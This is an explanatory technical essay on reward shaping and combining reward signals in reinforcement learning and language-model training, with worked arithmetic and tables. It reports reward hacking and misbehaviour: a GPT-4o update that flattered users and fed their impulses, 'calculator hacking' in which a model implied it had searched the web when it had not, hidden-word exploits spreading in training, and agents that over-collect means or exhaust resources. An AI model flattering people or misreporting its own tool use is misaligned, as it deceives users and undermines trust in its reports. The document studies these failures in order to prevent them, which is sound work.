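The bicycle agent could collect the same progress over and over because it never had to give any back. Ng and colleagues' remedy is to reward only changes in a potential. Write Φ(s) for the potential of a situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the side reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to its ordinary reward. The agent gains by moving to a more promising situation and loses by moving back. The γ is there because the agent arrives one step later than it leaves.

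To see what this does over a whole run, write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the situations the agent passes through. The discounted side rewards are

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each step begins by subtracting exactly what the step before it added. When we sum them, everything in the middle cancels, and after T steps what remains is

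γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the run ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds for a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γᵀ then approaches zero. The total therefore depends only on where the run starts, not on the route. Robots that start in the same place receive the same total side reward whether they deliver promptly, deliver slowly or circle forever, so the side reward can't change which of them does best.

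In the hospital, suppose the potential is 5 in the pharmacy and rises along the corridor towards the ward. A robot that spends four steps on a top-up and ends where it began gets

0.99⁴ × 5 − 5 = −0.197

from the potential, whatever it did in between. The original bonus of 1 per top-up added about 0.96 for the same four steps. Prompt delivery is now worth 8.18 − 5 = 3.18, and a top-up followed by delivery is worth 7.86 − 5 = 2.86. The gap of 0.32 is the same as it was without any side reward.

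Klassen points out that the relation holds for every policy, so near-best policies stay near-best. This also resolves the worry about hackable proxies, because a reward with a potential added ranks all policies exactly as the task reward does when they start from the same situation. That is the one useful exception that Skalse and colleagues' theorem leaves open. But the ranking stays the same even when the task reward is wrong, so if the task reward leaves out the people waiting for a shared machine, the shaped reward will too.

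Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is the only one that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Other side rewards can still be harmless in a particular, known environment. For example, the bonus of 0.2 per top-up is not derived from a potential, but it left prompt delivery as the best policy in endless runs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. A designer who relies on a side reward without the potential form has to recalculate whether it is harmless whenever the environment changes.

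### Where a potential comes from

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each situation. For the delivery robot this is 10 × 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of steps left to the ward. Each step towards the ward then earns a side reward of zero, because the discount cancels the rise in potential. In the pharmacy, standing still earns −0.08 and a step the wrong way earns −0.16. The robot therefore gets feedback on a wrong turn immediately, instead of having to wait for a delivery that might never happen.

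These values aren't known before training, but a rough estimate is enough. Klassen describes two estimates that Ng and colleagues tried on small grid worlds in which every step gives a reward of −1. In the first grid world, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a position eight squares away had a potential of −10. They also tried half that value, which tests how much the exact size matters.

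The second grid had four flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The potential was

−t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t at 20, each flag raises the potential by 4. This is a safe way to reward milestones. The agent can't collect a flag twice, and if it could drop one, it would lose the 4 again. For the hospital robot the milestones might be leaving the pharmacy, entering the lift and reaching the right floor.

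Writing such formulas by hand takes expertise, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that potentials for teams of agents usually depend on expert-written rules, which take a lot of labour to write and capture little of what people mean by common sense. They propose a generic potential that works from images instead. Under the theorem, a fixed image-based potential that misjudges some situations can mislead the agent during training, but it can't make a bad policy the best one.

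Language models offer another source of potentials. Yang and colleagues describe reward models that score each step of a solution, and cheaper methods that estimate a step's worth from the results of many attempts to finish the answer. The estimated chance of reaching a correct answer is close to an ideal potential. Language model training commonly sets γ to 1, so the side reward would be the change in that chance. If the chance starts at 0.5 and the next three steps take it to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the side rewards are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. The last step of the run subtracts 0.8, for a total of −0.5.

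Rewarding the model with the chance itself at every step would be a mistake, because the model could earn more by padding its solution with easy steps. Ten steps at 0.8 would earn 8, against perhaps 1 for a correct final answer. Yang and colleagues also mention evidence that the automated estimates are often worse than human labels. Such errors do more damage when the model collects the estimate as a reward at each step than when the estimate is used as a potential.

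### Ways to lose the guarantee

The most common mistake is failing to set the potential to zero at the end of a run. Suppose the robot works a fixed shift with no discounting, and its potential is 3 with a full battery and 0 otherwise. It starts with a half-full battery, which is enough for the trip. If the run stops at delivery and the robot keeps its potential, a robot that tops up first finishes with a total reward of 13 and one that delivers at once finishes with 10, so topping up earns a bonus again. Setting the potential to zero at the end subtracts 3 from the first robot's total on the last step, and both finish with 10.

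This must apply however a run ends, including by a crash or time limit. If a robot falls down the stairs next to the ward and keeps the high potential of that spot, it is rewarded as if it had nearly succeeded. For undiscounted tasks, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach the end, because a robot that could circle forever would never give back the potential it had gained.

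If a time limit exists only for convenience in training, the calculation still works as long as the potential drops to zero when time runs out. But an agent that can't observe the time can't predict this drop, so the sudden loss looks like a penalty for the state it was in. Including the remaining time in the agent's observations solves this.

A designer can also lose the guarantee by leaving out γ. Suppose the robot trains with a discount factor of 0.99 but its side reward is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It steps from a spot with potential 0 to one with potential 5, waits there for two steps and steps back. It gains 5 at the start and loses 5 three steps later, which discounting reduces to 4.85. Each lap therefore nets 0.15, and repeating it forever yields a total discounted reward of about 3.8. If the side reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the robot gets 4.95 for the step up, loses 0.05 for each step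 of waiting and loses 5 for stepping back. After discounting, these sum to zero.

The potential can depend on anything in the agent's situation, including the time, but the number the agent gains on arrival must also be the number it loses on departure. If a designer updates the potential between those two moments, the terms no longer cancel.

Even when these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that training will find it. Suppose the potential is 5 at the charger and 0 everywhere else. The best policy is still to deliver at once, but the first step out of the pharmacy now carries a penalty of 5, while waiting at the charger for ten steps carries a total penalty of less than 0.5. A robot that has experienced only the first few steps of each plan, and has not yet discovered the delivery reward, will rate leaving as much worse than waiting. Brown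 University's slides warn students that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. Longer training can still correct the problem, but a designer with a fixed budget may not be able to train for long enough.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, notes that earlier experiments in which potentials sped up learning also mostly used grid worlds and other simple systems. Most of the successful robots had learned from direct bonuses, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. So a bonus without a potential often works, and the main argument for a potential is that the designer doesn't have to find every loop.

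A potential also can't express something people want for its own sake. Designers often give an agent a small bonus for each step that it stays upright or keeps operating. *Goal Hijacking*, an essay on side rewards that take over from the task, warns that such an agent may avoid finishing because finishing ends the bonuses. A potential of −5 throughout the run gives the same kind of bonus, 0.05 per step with γ at 0.99, and then 5 on the last step to make up for all the bonuses the agent will miss. That removes the reason to avoid finishing, but also the reason to avoid falling over, because a fall ends the run and earns the same 5. If falls matter, the penalty for them belongs in the task reward.

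### Bonuses that the agent can earn only once

Sometimes a designer can recognize a useful milestone but can't say how promising every situation is. A simple option is to reward the milestone only the first time the agent reaches it in each run. This rules out endless loops but doesn't preserve the best policy, as the hospital robot example shows. The table gives the return of three plans when runs end on delivery and γ is 0.99.

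| Side reward | Deliver at once | Top up once, then deliver | Top up forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.18 | 7.86 | 0 |
| 1 for every top-up | 8.18 | 8.82 | 24.4 |
| 1 for the first top-up only | 8.18 | 8.82 | 0.96 |
| 1 for the first top-up, cancelled on delivery | 8.18 | 7.86 | 0.96 |
| Potential of 5 in the pharmacy | 3.18 | 2.86 | −5 |

If only the first top-up earns a bonus, the robot makes one unnecessary top-up and then delivers. It starts doing this at a bonus of 0.34, the same threshold as for endless top-ups, because the choice between topping up now and leaving is the same in both cases. With the limit, a bonus that is too large delays the delivery by four steps instead of preventing it.

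Mirchandani and colleagues go further and cancel the bonuses if the agent succeeds. One neural network detects whether the agent has completed a simple instruction such as "go to the red ball". A second learns from successful runs which simple instructions are relevant to the current task. The agent gets a fixed bonus for completing each relevant instruction, at most once per run. If it then completes the task, the final reward falls by the sum of the bonuses, each increased to make up for discounting. For example, a bonus of 1 at step 4 leads to a deduction of 1.22 at step 24, which cancels it exactly after discounting. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with artificial instructions, the method needed fewer attempts to learn than ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier form of language-based shaping.

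Failed runs keep their bonuses, which gives an untrained agent something to learn from. The bonuses therefore must not add up to more than success is worth. For the delivery robot, the limit is about 8.5 for a single top-up bonus, 25 times higher than without the cancellation. A designer who rewards ten milestones has to divide that amount among them.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

If designers can't name any useful milestones, they can reward the agent for exploring. *Goal Hijacking* describes three common forms of this bonus, which researchers call intrinsic motivation or curiosity. An agent may earn it when its prediction of what happens next turns out wrong, when it visits unfamiliar situations, or when it gains control over its surroundings. Training then uses

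total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

where β sets how much curiosity counts.

A curiosity bonus works best when it runs out, but in a large enough environment it may not. The essay compares an agent that reaches its goal with one that keeps finding new things to look at, as it does for top-ups. If the bonus at each step, after multiplying by β, is never more than b, endless exploration can be worth up to b / (1 − γ), or 100b with γ at 0.99. The delivery is worth 8.18, so it is certain to be worth more than endless exploration only if b is below about 0.08, less than a hundredth of the delivery reward.

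This can go wrong in a small environment too, if it contains a screen of random noise. In the standard example, an agent exploring a maze finds a television showing noise and stays to watch because it can never predict the next picture. Suppose a screen in the pharmacy shows 0 or 1 at random at each step, and the robot's bonus is its squared prediction error. The best possible prediction is always 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the bonus is 0.25 per step however long the robot trains. Watching forever is worth 25, about three times the delivery. The same problem arose naturally when the Pokémon agent stayed beside the animated water and flowers.

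Rewarding unfamiliar pictures instead of prediction errors doesn't necessarily help. Even a black-and-white screen of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible pictures, so nearly every one is new to an agent that counts exact pictures. Rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions would be safer, since predictions of pure noise stop improving.

*Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that shrink each time the agent returns to a situation, and claims that this keeps the total finite. That is true only if the bonuses shrink fast enough. A bonus of 1/N² on the Nth visit never adds up to more than 1.65, but a bonus of 1/√N adds up to almost 200 after 10,000 visits and keeps growing. With 1/√N, the robot has to visit a situation about 150 times before the bonus falls below the safe level of 0.08. In a building with 10,000 situations that the robot can tell apart, this takes at least 1.5 million steps.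 A shrinking bonus also can't solve the problem that the essay begins with, an environment that never runs out of new situations.

The essay's other main proposal is to keep the agent's policy close to one trained without curiosity. This gives some protection if that policy can already do the task. But designers usually add curiosity because training without it fails, and in those cases the agent has to stay close to a policy that doesn't work.

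Another option is to reduce β to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent has visited, so that the last part of training uses the task reward alone. This stops the agent from watching the noisy screen if it has found the task reward by then and trains for long enough afterwards to unlearn the habit. If it hasn't found the task reward, it has to look for it without the helper reward.

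Curiosity can also be expressed as a potential, even though novelty isn't a fixed property of a place. The designer records the bonuses given during a run and deducts them at the end, adjusted for discounting, whether or not the agent succeeded. Every run that ends then has a total discounted bonus of zero, so curiosity can influence what the agent tries but not which policy is best. Runs need a time limit, because the bonuses are never deducted from a run that doesn't end. The deductions can become very large. With γ at 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 300-step run requires a deduction about 20 times as large at the end. The agent also needs to observe how much will be deducted, or the final deduction will look like a punishment for finishing.

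### Choosing between them

The choice depends mostly on what the designer knows about the task, and it makes sense to try the options in this order.

1. Use no side reward if the untrained agent already succeeds now and then. At one success in 100 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains about ten successes to learn from. This will often be true of a language model that has had earlier training.
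2. Use a potential if successes are too rare but there is a reasonable way to score how close each situation is to completion. Distance, ordered milestones and an estimated chance of success all qualify. Before training, add up the side rewards for a few loops and for every way that a run can end, and check that each total matches the formula.
3. Use a one-time bonus if it is possible to detect a milestone but not to score the situations in between. Cancel it on success, and keep the sum of all such bonuses below the discounted value of the task.
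4. Use a fading curiosity bonus if nobody can say what the milestones are. Look for sources of endless novelty first, such as screens, animations and random text. Then finish training with the bonus at zero, and judge the agent only on runs from that last stage.

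## Combining several reward signals when training a language model

The hospital robot had one helper reward, but developers of language models usually add up several scores for each answer: whether it is correct, whether people like it, whether its tone and format are right, how long it is and how it uses tools. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training combined rewards for correct outcomes with a length penalty and a reward for consistent language.

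Yang and colleagues sort such scores by where they come from. Some come from fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program's tests. Others come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers can also ask a language model to grade the answer directly. A rule can measure an answer's length exactly but not its clarity. Reward models and language-model graders can assess clarity, but they make mistakes that the model being trained may learn to exploit.

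### What a weight decides

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same question. Answer A scores 0.8 on the task and 0.4 on user approval, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the task has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are

- A: 0.8 + 0.4w
- B: 0.6 + 0.7w

B scores 0.2 lower on the task and 0.3 higher on approval, so it has the higher total reward once w exceeds 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. Some developers make the weights sum to 1 instead, in which case B has the higher total once approval gets more than 40% of the weight. Comparing the weights of two systems therefore requires knowing which convention each one uses.

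Each pair of answers has its own flip point, whereas the hospital robot had one for each setting. An answer that is 0.05 worse than A on the task and 0.3 better on approval wins at any approval weight above 0.17. If two answers do equally well on the task, the one with higher approval wins at any positive weight.

Small weights can also add up. With approval weighted at 0.5, A wins by 1.00 to 0.95. Suppose the developers add another signal, weighted at 0.2, that also gives A 0.4 and B 0.7. If this were the only side reward, A would win by 0.88 to 0.74. With both side rewards, B wins by 1.09 to 1.08, a problem that testing each signal separately would have missed.

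A signal's weight is also a poor guide to its influence unless the developer knows how much the scores vary. Suppose four answers score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 on the task, while their length scores range from 0 to 1. Even with a weight of 0.1, length can change the total by 0.1, while the task score can change it by no more than 0.03. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, warns that a component with widely varying scores can dominate the total even when other components have substantial weights.

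### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a combination of reward signals that went wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was too eager to please, and it not only flattered people but also fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

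The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Similarly, the two side rewards were harmless separately but together outweighed the main reward.

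OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up signal probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Blaming the signal alone would be too simple, though, and OpenAI also considers it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The post gives no weights and does not compare the model with one trained without the new signal, so the size of the signal's contribution is unknown.

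OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started using the same kind of data as a training reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in such a trial even if its answers haven't improved. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

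### How a tiny bonus can count in full

The weighted total isn't always what drives training. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and training compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

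The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a hard question and all of them fail, but one earns a style bonus of b. The rewards are b, 0, 0 and 0, the average is b/4 and the spread is 0.433b. The styled answer's advantage is

(b − b/4) / 0.433b = 1.73

The bonus b cancels out, so the advantage is 1.73 whether b is 0.1 or 0.001. The other three answers get −0.58 each. Training therefore pushes towards the style as hard as it would push towards the only correct answer in a group of four.

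The figure of 1.73 uses the standard deviation as *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it, with the squared differences averaged over all four answers. Dividing their sum by three instead, which matches Liu and colleagues' worked examples, gives 1.5. The advantage grows with the size of the group, so a lone bonus among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.87 by the first formula. Some implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only against bonuses of about the same size as the constant. With a constant of 0.0001, a bonus of 0.001 still gets an advantage of 1.41.

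The bonus matters much less when the answers differ on the task. If one answer is correct and earns 1, another fails but earns a style bonus of 0.1, and the other two earn nothing, the advantages are 1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65. Training then discourages the styled failure almost as much as the plain ones. If all four answers are correct and only one earns the bonus, that answer's advantage is again 1.73. A small side reward therefore has the most influence on questions that are too hard or too easy for the model.

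Experiments on a small scale fit this arithmetic. For Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to write short passages that had to pass checks such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". A visible reward measured success on the checks. A hidden reward went to any answer that contained an arbitrary word, such as "silver", which the instructions never asked for. Training used

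(1 − h) × visible reward + h × hidden reward

where h is the hidden reward's weight. The company then varied how the checks produced the visible reward.

| Visible reward | Its level during training | Steps until half the answers earned the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing: pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
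| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the model could hardly ever earn the visible reward and slowest when it could steadily earn more, but even the best setting only delayed the spread. Prime Intellect reports one figure for each setting, so the difference between 47 and 51 may be chance, though the difference between 38 and 77 is less likely to be.

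The exploit spread even when it was rare at first, though it took longer. In a separate experiment with stories about an ancient forest, the word "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and appeared in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps. Training also changed what the stories were about, and the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points although that word was not rewarded.

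Two obvious countermeasures backfired. Prime Intellect added a check that banned the letter "v", and so the word "silver", but this made the visible reward harder to earn and the model turned to the hidden one. In another run, the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours and picked up the habit at step 41 instead of step 64. With the same instruction, a model with 3 billion parameters picked it up at step 53 instead of step 66. A much larger model might handle the instruction better. The result for the extra check seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on how hard the task is for the model.

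### Goblins and calculators

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors to a single style reward. The increase began with GPT-5.1, and after that model's release the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful, and training included a reward for following that style. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other ChatGPT answers. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the style reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many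 datasets it audited, and 16 out of 21 would be weaker evidence than 160 out of 210.

The style reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to answers without them, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's explanation for the spread is plausible but not certain, because the evidence is a parallel rise rather than a comparison with a model trained without the style reward.

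A habit in tool use can mislead people more seriously than a stray goblin in an answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, so a user could think it had done research when it hadn't. In the sampled ChatGPT traffic, the rate was about 11 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4.

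A reward that counted uses of the web tool without checking their purpose would produce this behaviour, since a trivial sum in the browser would earn as much as a real search. But the behaviour alone doesn't show what training rewarded, so a developer would have to check how the tool reward scored these answers to confirm the cause.

### What each remedy does to the small case

The table uses the earlier group of four answers, one of which has the rewarded style. It shows that answer's advantage under different ways of handling a style bonus of 0.1.

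| Method | All four fail | Another answer succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards, then divide by the spread | 1.73 | −0.42 | 1.73 |
| Same, with the bonus capped at 0.05 | 1.73 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| Same, with the bonus paid only for success | 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Add the rewards, don't divide | 0.08 | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| Normalise each signal, then weight style at 0.1 | 0.17 | −0.40 | 0.17 |

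The rows without the usual division are on slightly different scales. For comparison, when only one answer is correct and one of the incorrect answers gets the bonus, the correct answer receives 0.73 in the fourth row and 1.67 in the fifth.

### Paying the side reward only for success

Developers call this conditioning or gating. For answers A and B, suppose approval counts only if the task score is at least 0.7. B then gets no credit for approval, so A wins at every weight. If the threshold is 0.5, both answers pass, and B wins again once the weight exceeds 0.67. Gating is therefore most reliable when an answer can only succeed or fail, with no scores in between.

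Liu and colleagues tested gating on competition mathematics. They gave DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. A smaller model nearly maximized the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

The researchers first tried lowering the weight on length. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Ties in correctness may be part of the reason, since when two answers are both correct or both wrong, the shorter one scores higher at any positive weight.

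They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The results below are for AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. "Separate" is Liu and colleagues' own method, which normalises the signals separately before adding them.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
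| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and by 4.6 with separate normalisation, but many more answers went over the limit. On four other sets of problems, gating with GRPO lowered accuracy on three and left it unchanged on the fourth. With separate normalisation, accuracy rose on two, fell slightly on one and stayed the same on one. It's therefore safer to expect gating to protect the task from a competing reward than to improve task performance in general.

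The case for gating is stronger when the side reward has no natural limit. Hu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers that differed from other answers in its group, so that it would explore more ways of solving a problem. When every answer could earn this bonus, the answers became much longer, because long answers scored as more diverse, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. When only correct answers could earn the bonus, the model averaged between 42.3 and 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, depending on the measure of diversity. A version of GRPO without the bonus averaged 40.7.

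Hu and colleagues also present their bonus as a potential, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if it returns to zero at the end of an answer. Their potential doesn't return to zero. By their own derivation, each complete answer keeps a bonus for its diversity, so the guarantee doesn't apply. This fits the failure they saw when every answer could earn the bonus.

Gating removes the side reward when the model is failing, which is when a helper reward would be most useful. In a separate experiment on tool use, Liu and colleagues started with a model that produced the required format only 4.7% of the time. If a tool call must be in the right format to count as correct, that model would almost never receive a format reward given only for correct calls. Gating therefore suits extras such as brevity and style, but not a step the model must master before it can succeed at all.

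How well the gate works also depends on the check for success. For a reward on web searches, requiring only a correct final answer is too weak, because the model could do a pointless sum in the browser and answer from memory. The condition should be that the answer relies on something the search returned.

Gating wouldn't have prevented the goblins, because a correct answer with a goblin in it still earns the style reward. The last column of the table shows the same problem, since when every answer succeeds, they all pass the gate and their rewards differ only because of style.

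### Capping the side reward

A cap limits how much a side reward can add. If approval can contribute at most 0.19, A scores higher than B at every weight, because A leads by 0.2 on the task. If the task is pass or fail and worth 1, keeping the sum of all side rewards below 1 guarantees that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

This protection discards information. With a weight of 1 and a cap of 0.19, A's approval score of 0.4 and B's of 0.7 both count as 0.19, so approval no longer distinguishes A from B. If task scores can differ by very small amounts, no useful cap is low enough to protect every difference.

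Capping also doesn't help in a group where every answer fails, because dividing by the spread scales the capped bonus back up to 1.73. Gradually reducing the side reward's weight has the same weakness, because the advantage in such a group stays at 1.73 until the weight is zero or so small that the constant in the divisor outweighs the spread. This is another reason to finish training with the side reward's weight at exactly zero.

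Hu and colleagues cap their diversity bonus and gradually reduce its weight. Their main comparison varies only which answers can earn the bonus, so it doesn't show how much the cap contributes.

### Normalising each signal separately

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, calculate an advantage for each signal within the group, multiply it by the signal's weight and add the results. They then rescale the totals across the whole batch of questions. When every answer to a question fails, the task reward contributes nothing and the styled answer gets 1.73 times the style weight. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.17 and a weight of 0.001 gives almost nothing, so the weight again controls the size of the bonus. But if the model fails every question in the batch, the final rescaling restores the bonus to full strength.

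Adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that the update then depends only on the totals, so it treats different trade-offs with the same total identically. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising the rewards separately gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

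Neither method preserves every distinction between answers. Suppose the long answers in a group are all correct and the short ones are all wrong, so that every answer earns either the task reward or the length reward but never both. The totals are all equal, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. With equal weights, Liu and colleagues' method learns nothing either, because its two sets of advantages are exact opposites and sum to zero, although they present a group like this as one where their method helps.

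The measured gains are modest. In the tool-use experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 30.2% to 32.8% in accuracy and from 76.3% to 80.7% in correct formatting, averaged over five runs. In a model twice that size, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%. On programming tasks with two rewards, the share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO. With three rewards, the share was about the same, but the programs had fewer bugs and fewer answers were too long. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

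The main danger is switching to separate normalisation without resetting the weights. Suppose one of four answers is correct and another is wrong but has the rewarded style. With equal weights, each of the two gets 1.73 for its own signal and −0.58 for the other, so both end up with 1.15 and training reinforces them equally. A style bonus that used to be 0.1 has to become a weight of 0.1 applied after normalisation, or its influence rises steeply. The batch rescaling is also necessary, since some runs failed to converge without it.

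Dropping the division is simpler and also shrinks the tiny bonus in the table. Liu and colleagues tried this in the tool-use experiment. Average accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below GRPO's, and the model scored 0% on following the required format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the difference in scale may have contributed. A developer who drops the division has to balance the sizes of the rewards by hand.

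### Auditing one signal at a time

The other remedies limit how much a side reward can do. An audit looks at what the side reward is actually paying for, and this is how OpenAI found the source of the goblins. It works on answers that training has already produced:

1. Choose a feature, such as a word, a compliment or a browser call.
2. For each question, separate the answers with the feature from the answers without it.
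3. Calculate the average score of both sets on each reward signal separately.
4. Look for a signal that favours the feature across many sets of questions, and check whether the task gives it any reason to.

The last step needs human judgement. Answers with browser calls may score higher on correctness because searching helps, and good answers may need to be longer.

This costs much less than another training run, but someone has to suspect a particular feature first. OpenAI knew to look for goblins because users and staff had complained about the model's manner and verbal tics. A developer who has no particular feature in mind can compare the highest and lowest scoring answers to the same questions under each signal, looking for differences unrelated to quality.

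An audit of separate signals can also miss a problem that exists only in the mixture, as happened with the GPT-4o update. Developers can check for this with little compute by saving every signal's score for every answer, recomputing the totals with one signal left out, and counting how often the winning answer changes. If removing a side reward often changes the winner to an answer with a better task score, the side reward's weight is too high. For group-based training, developers should also recompute the advantages, because the totals alone won't show that a tiny bonus has become an advantage of 1.73.

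A stricter test is to train the model again without the signal. Testing six signals this way takes six extra runs, and leaving out each pair takes another 15. Few developers could afford that for a large model, though Prime Intellect ran its small experiments for less than a dollar each.

Rescoring saved answers can reveal only habits that the model had when it wrote them. A sample of 1,000 stories from before training would have contained "Tuesday" once or twice, but after 100 training steps nearly half of the model's stories contained it. The audit therefore needs fresh answers at intervals during training.

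## Training an agent so that it does not come to value the means

An agent can learn to hoard even when every reward signal is correct. Suppose the hospital robot's designers remove the top-up reward and reward only deliveries. In training, the robot always starts with too little charge for the trip, so it has to top up before leaving. "Always top up first" and "top up if the battery is low" then earn the same reward, and always topping up may be easier to learn because the robot can ignore its battery gauge.

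A few exceptions may not help much. If 2% of training runs start with a full battery, a needless top-up in those runs lowers the value of the delivery from 8.18 to 7.86. Averaged over all runs, always topping up lowers the return by 0.0064, which is less than a tenth of 1% and hard to detect among the random differences between runs. In a hospital where robots start each trip fully charged, the same policy would delay every delivery.

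### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of goal misgeneralization in a maze game. The agent picked up keys by walking over them and opened a chest by reaching it with a key, which used up the key. It was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent that focused on finding keys would come across plenty of chests on the way.

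The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were now useless, but the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

Collecting spare keys earned nothing and delayed the reward from the last chest, but training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of a chest by only about 5%. The agent loses much more if it runs out of time and never opens the chest. Discounting alone therefore provides only a weak training signal against over-collection, even in mazes with spare keys.

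In this experiment the researchers changed the mazes between training and testing. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent failed without any such change, because it created the new conditions itself by destroying the monsters. A designer who checks only that the agent's work starts out like its training would miss this kind of failure.

An agent that keeps learning while it works may correct the problem too late. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop trees in a small grid where trees grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it usually cleared all the trees and got almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it drove them extinct, and further learning could not restore them.

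### When a means can replace the end

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

- Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves, and in a new maze it just fails.
- Some other goal must go along with the intended one in training and come apart from it later. An agent that earned high reward in training must have been pursuing something that went along with reward there.

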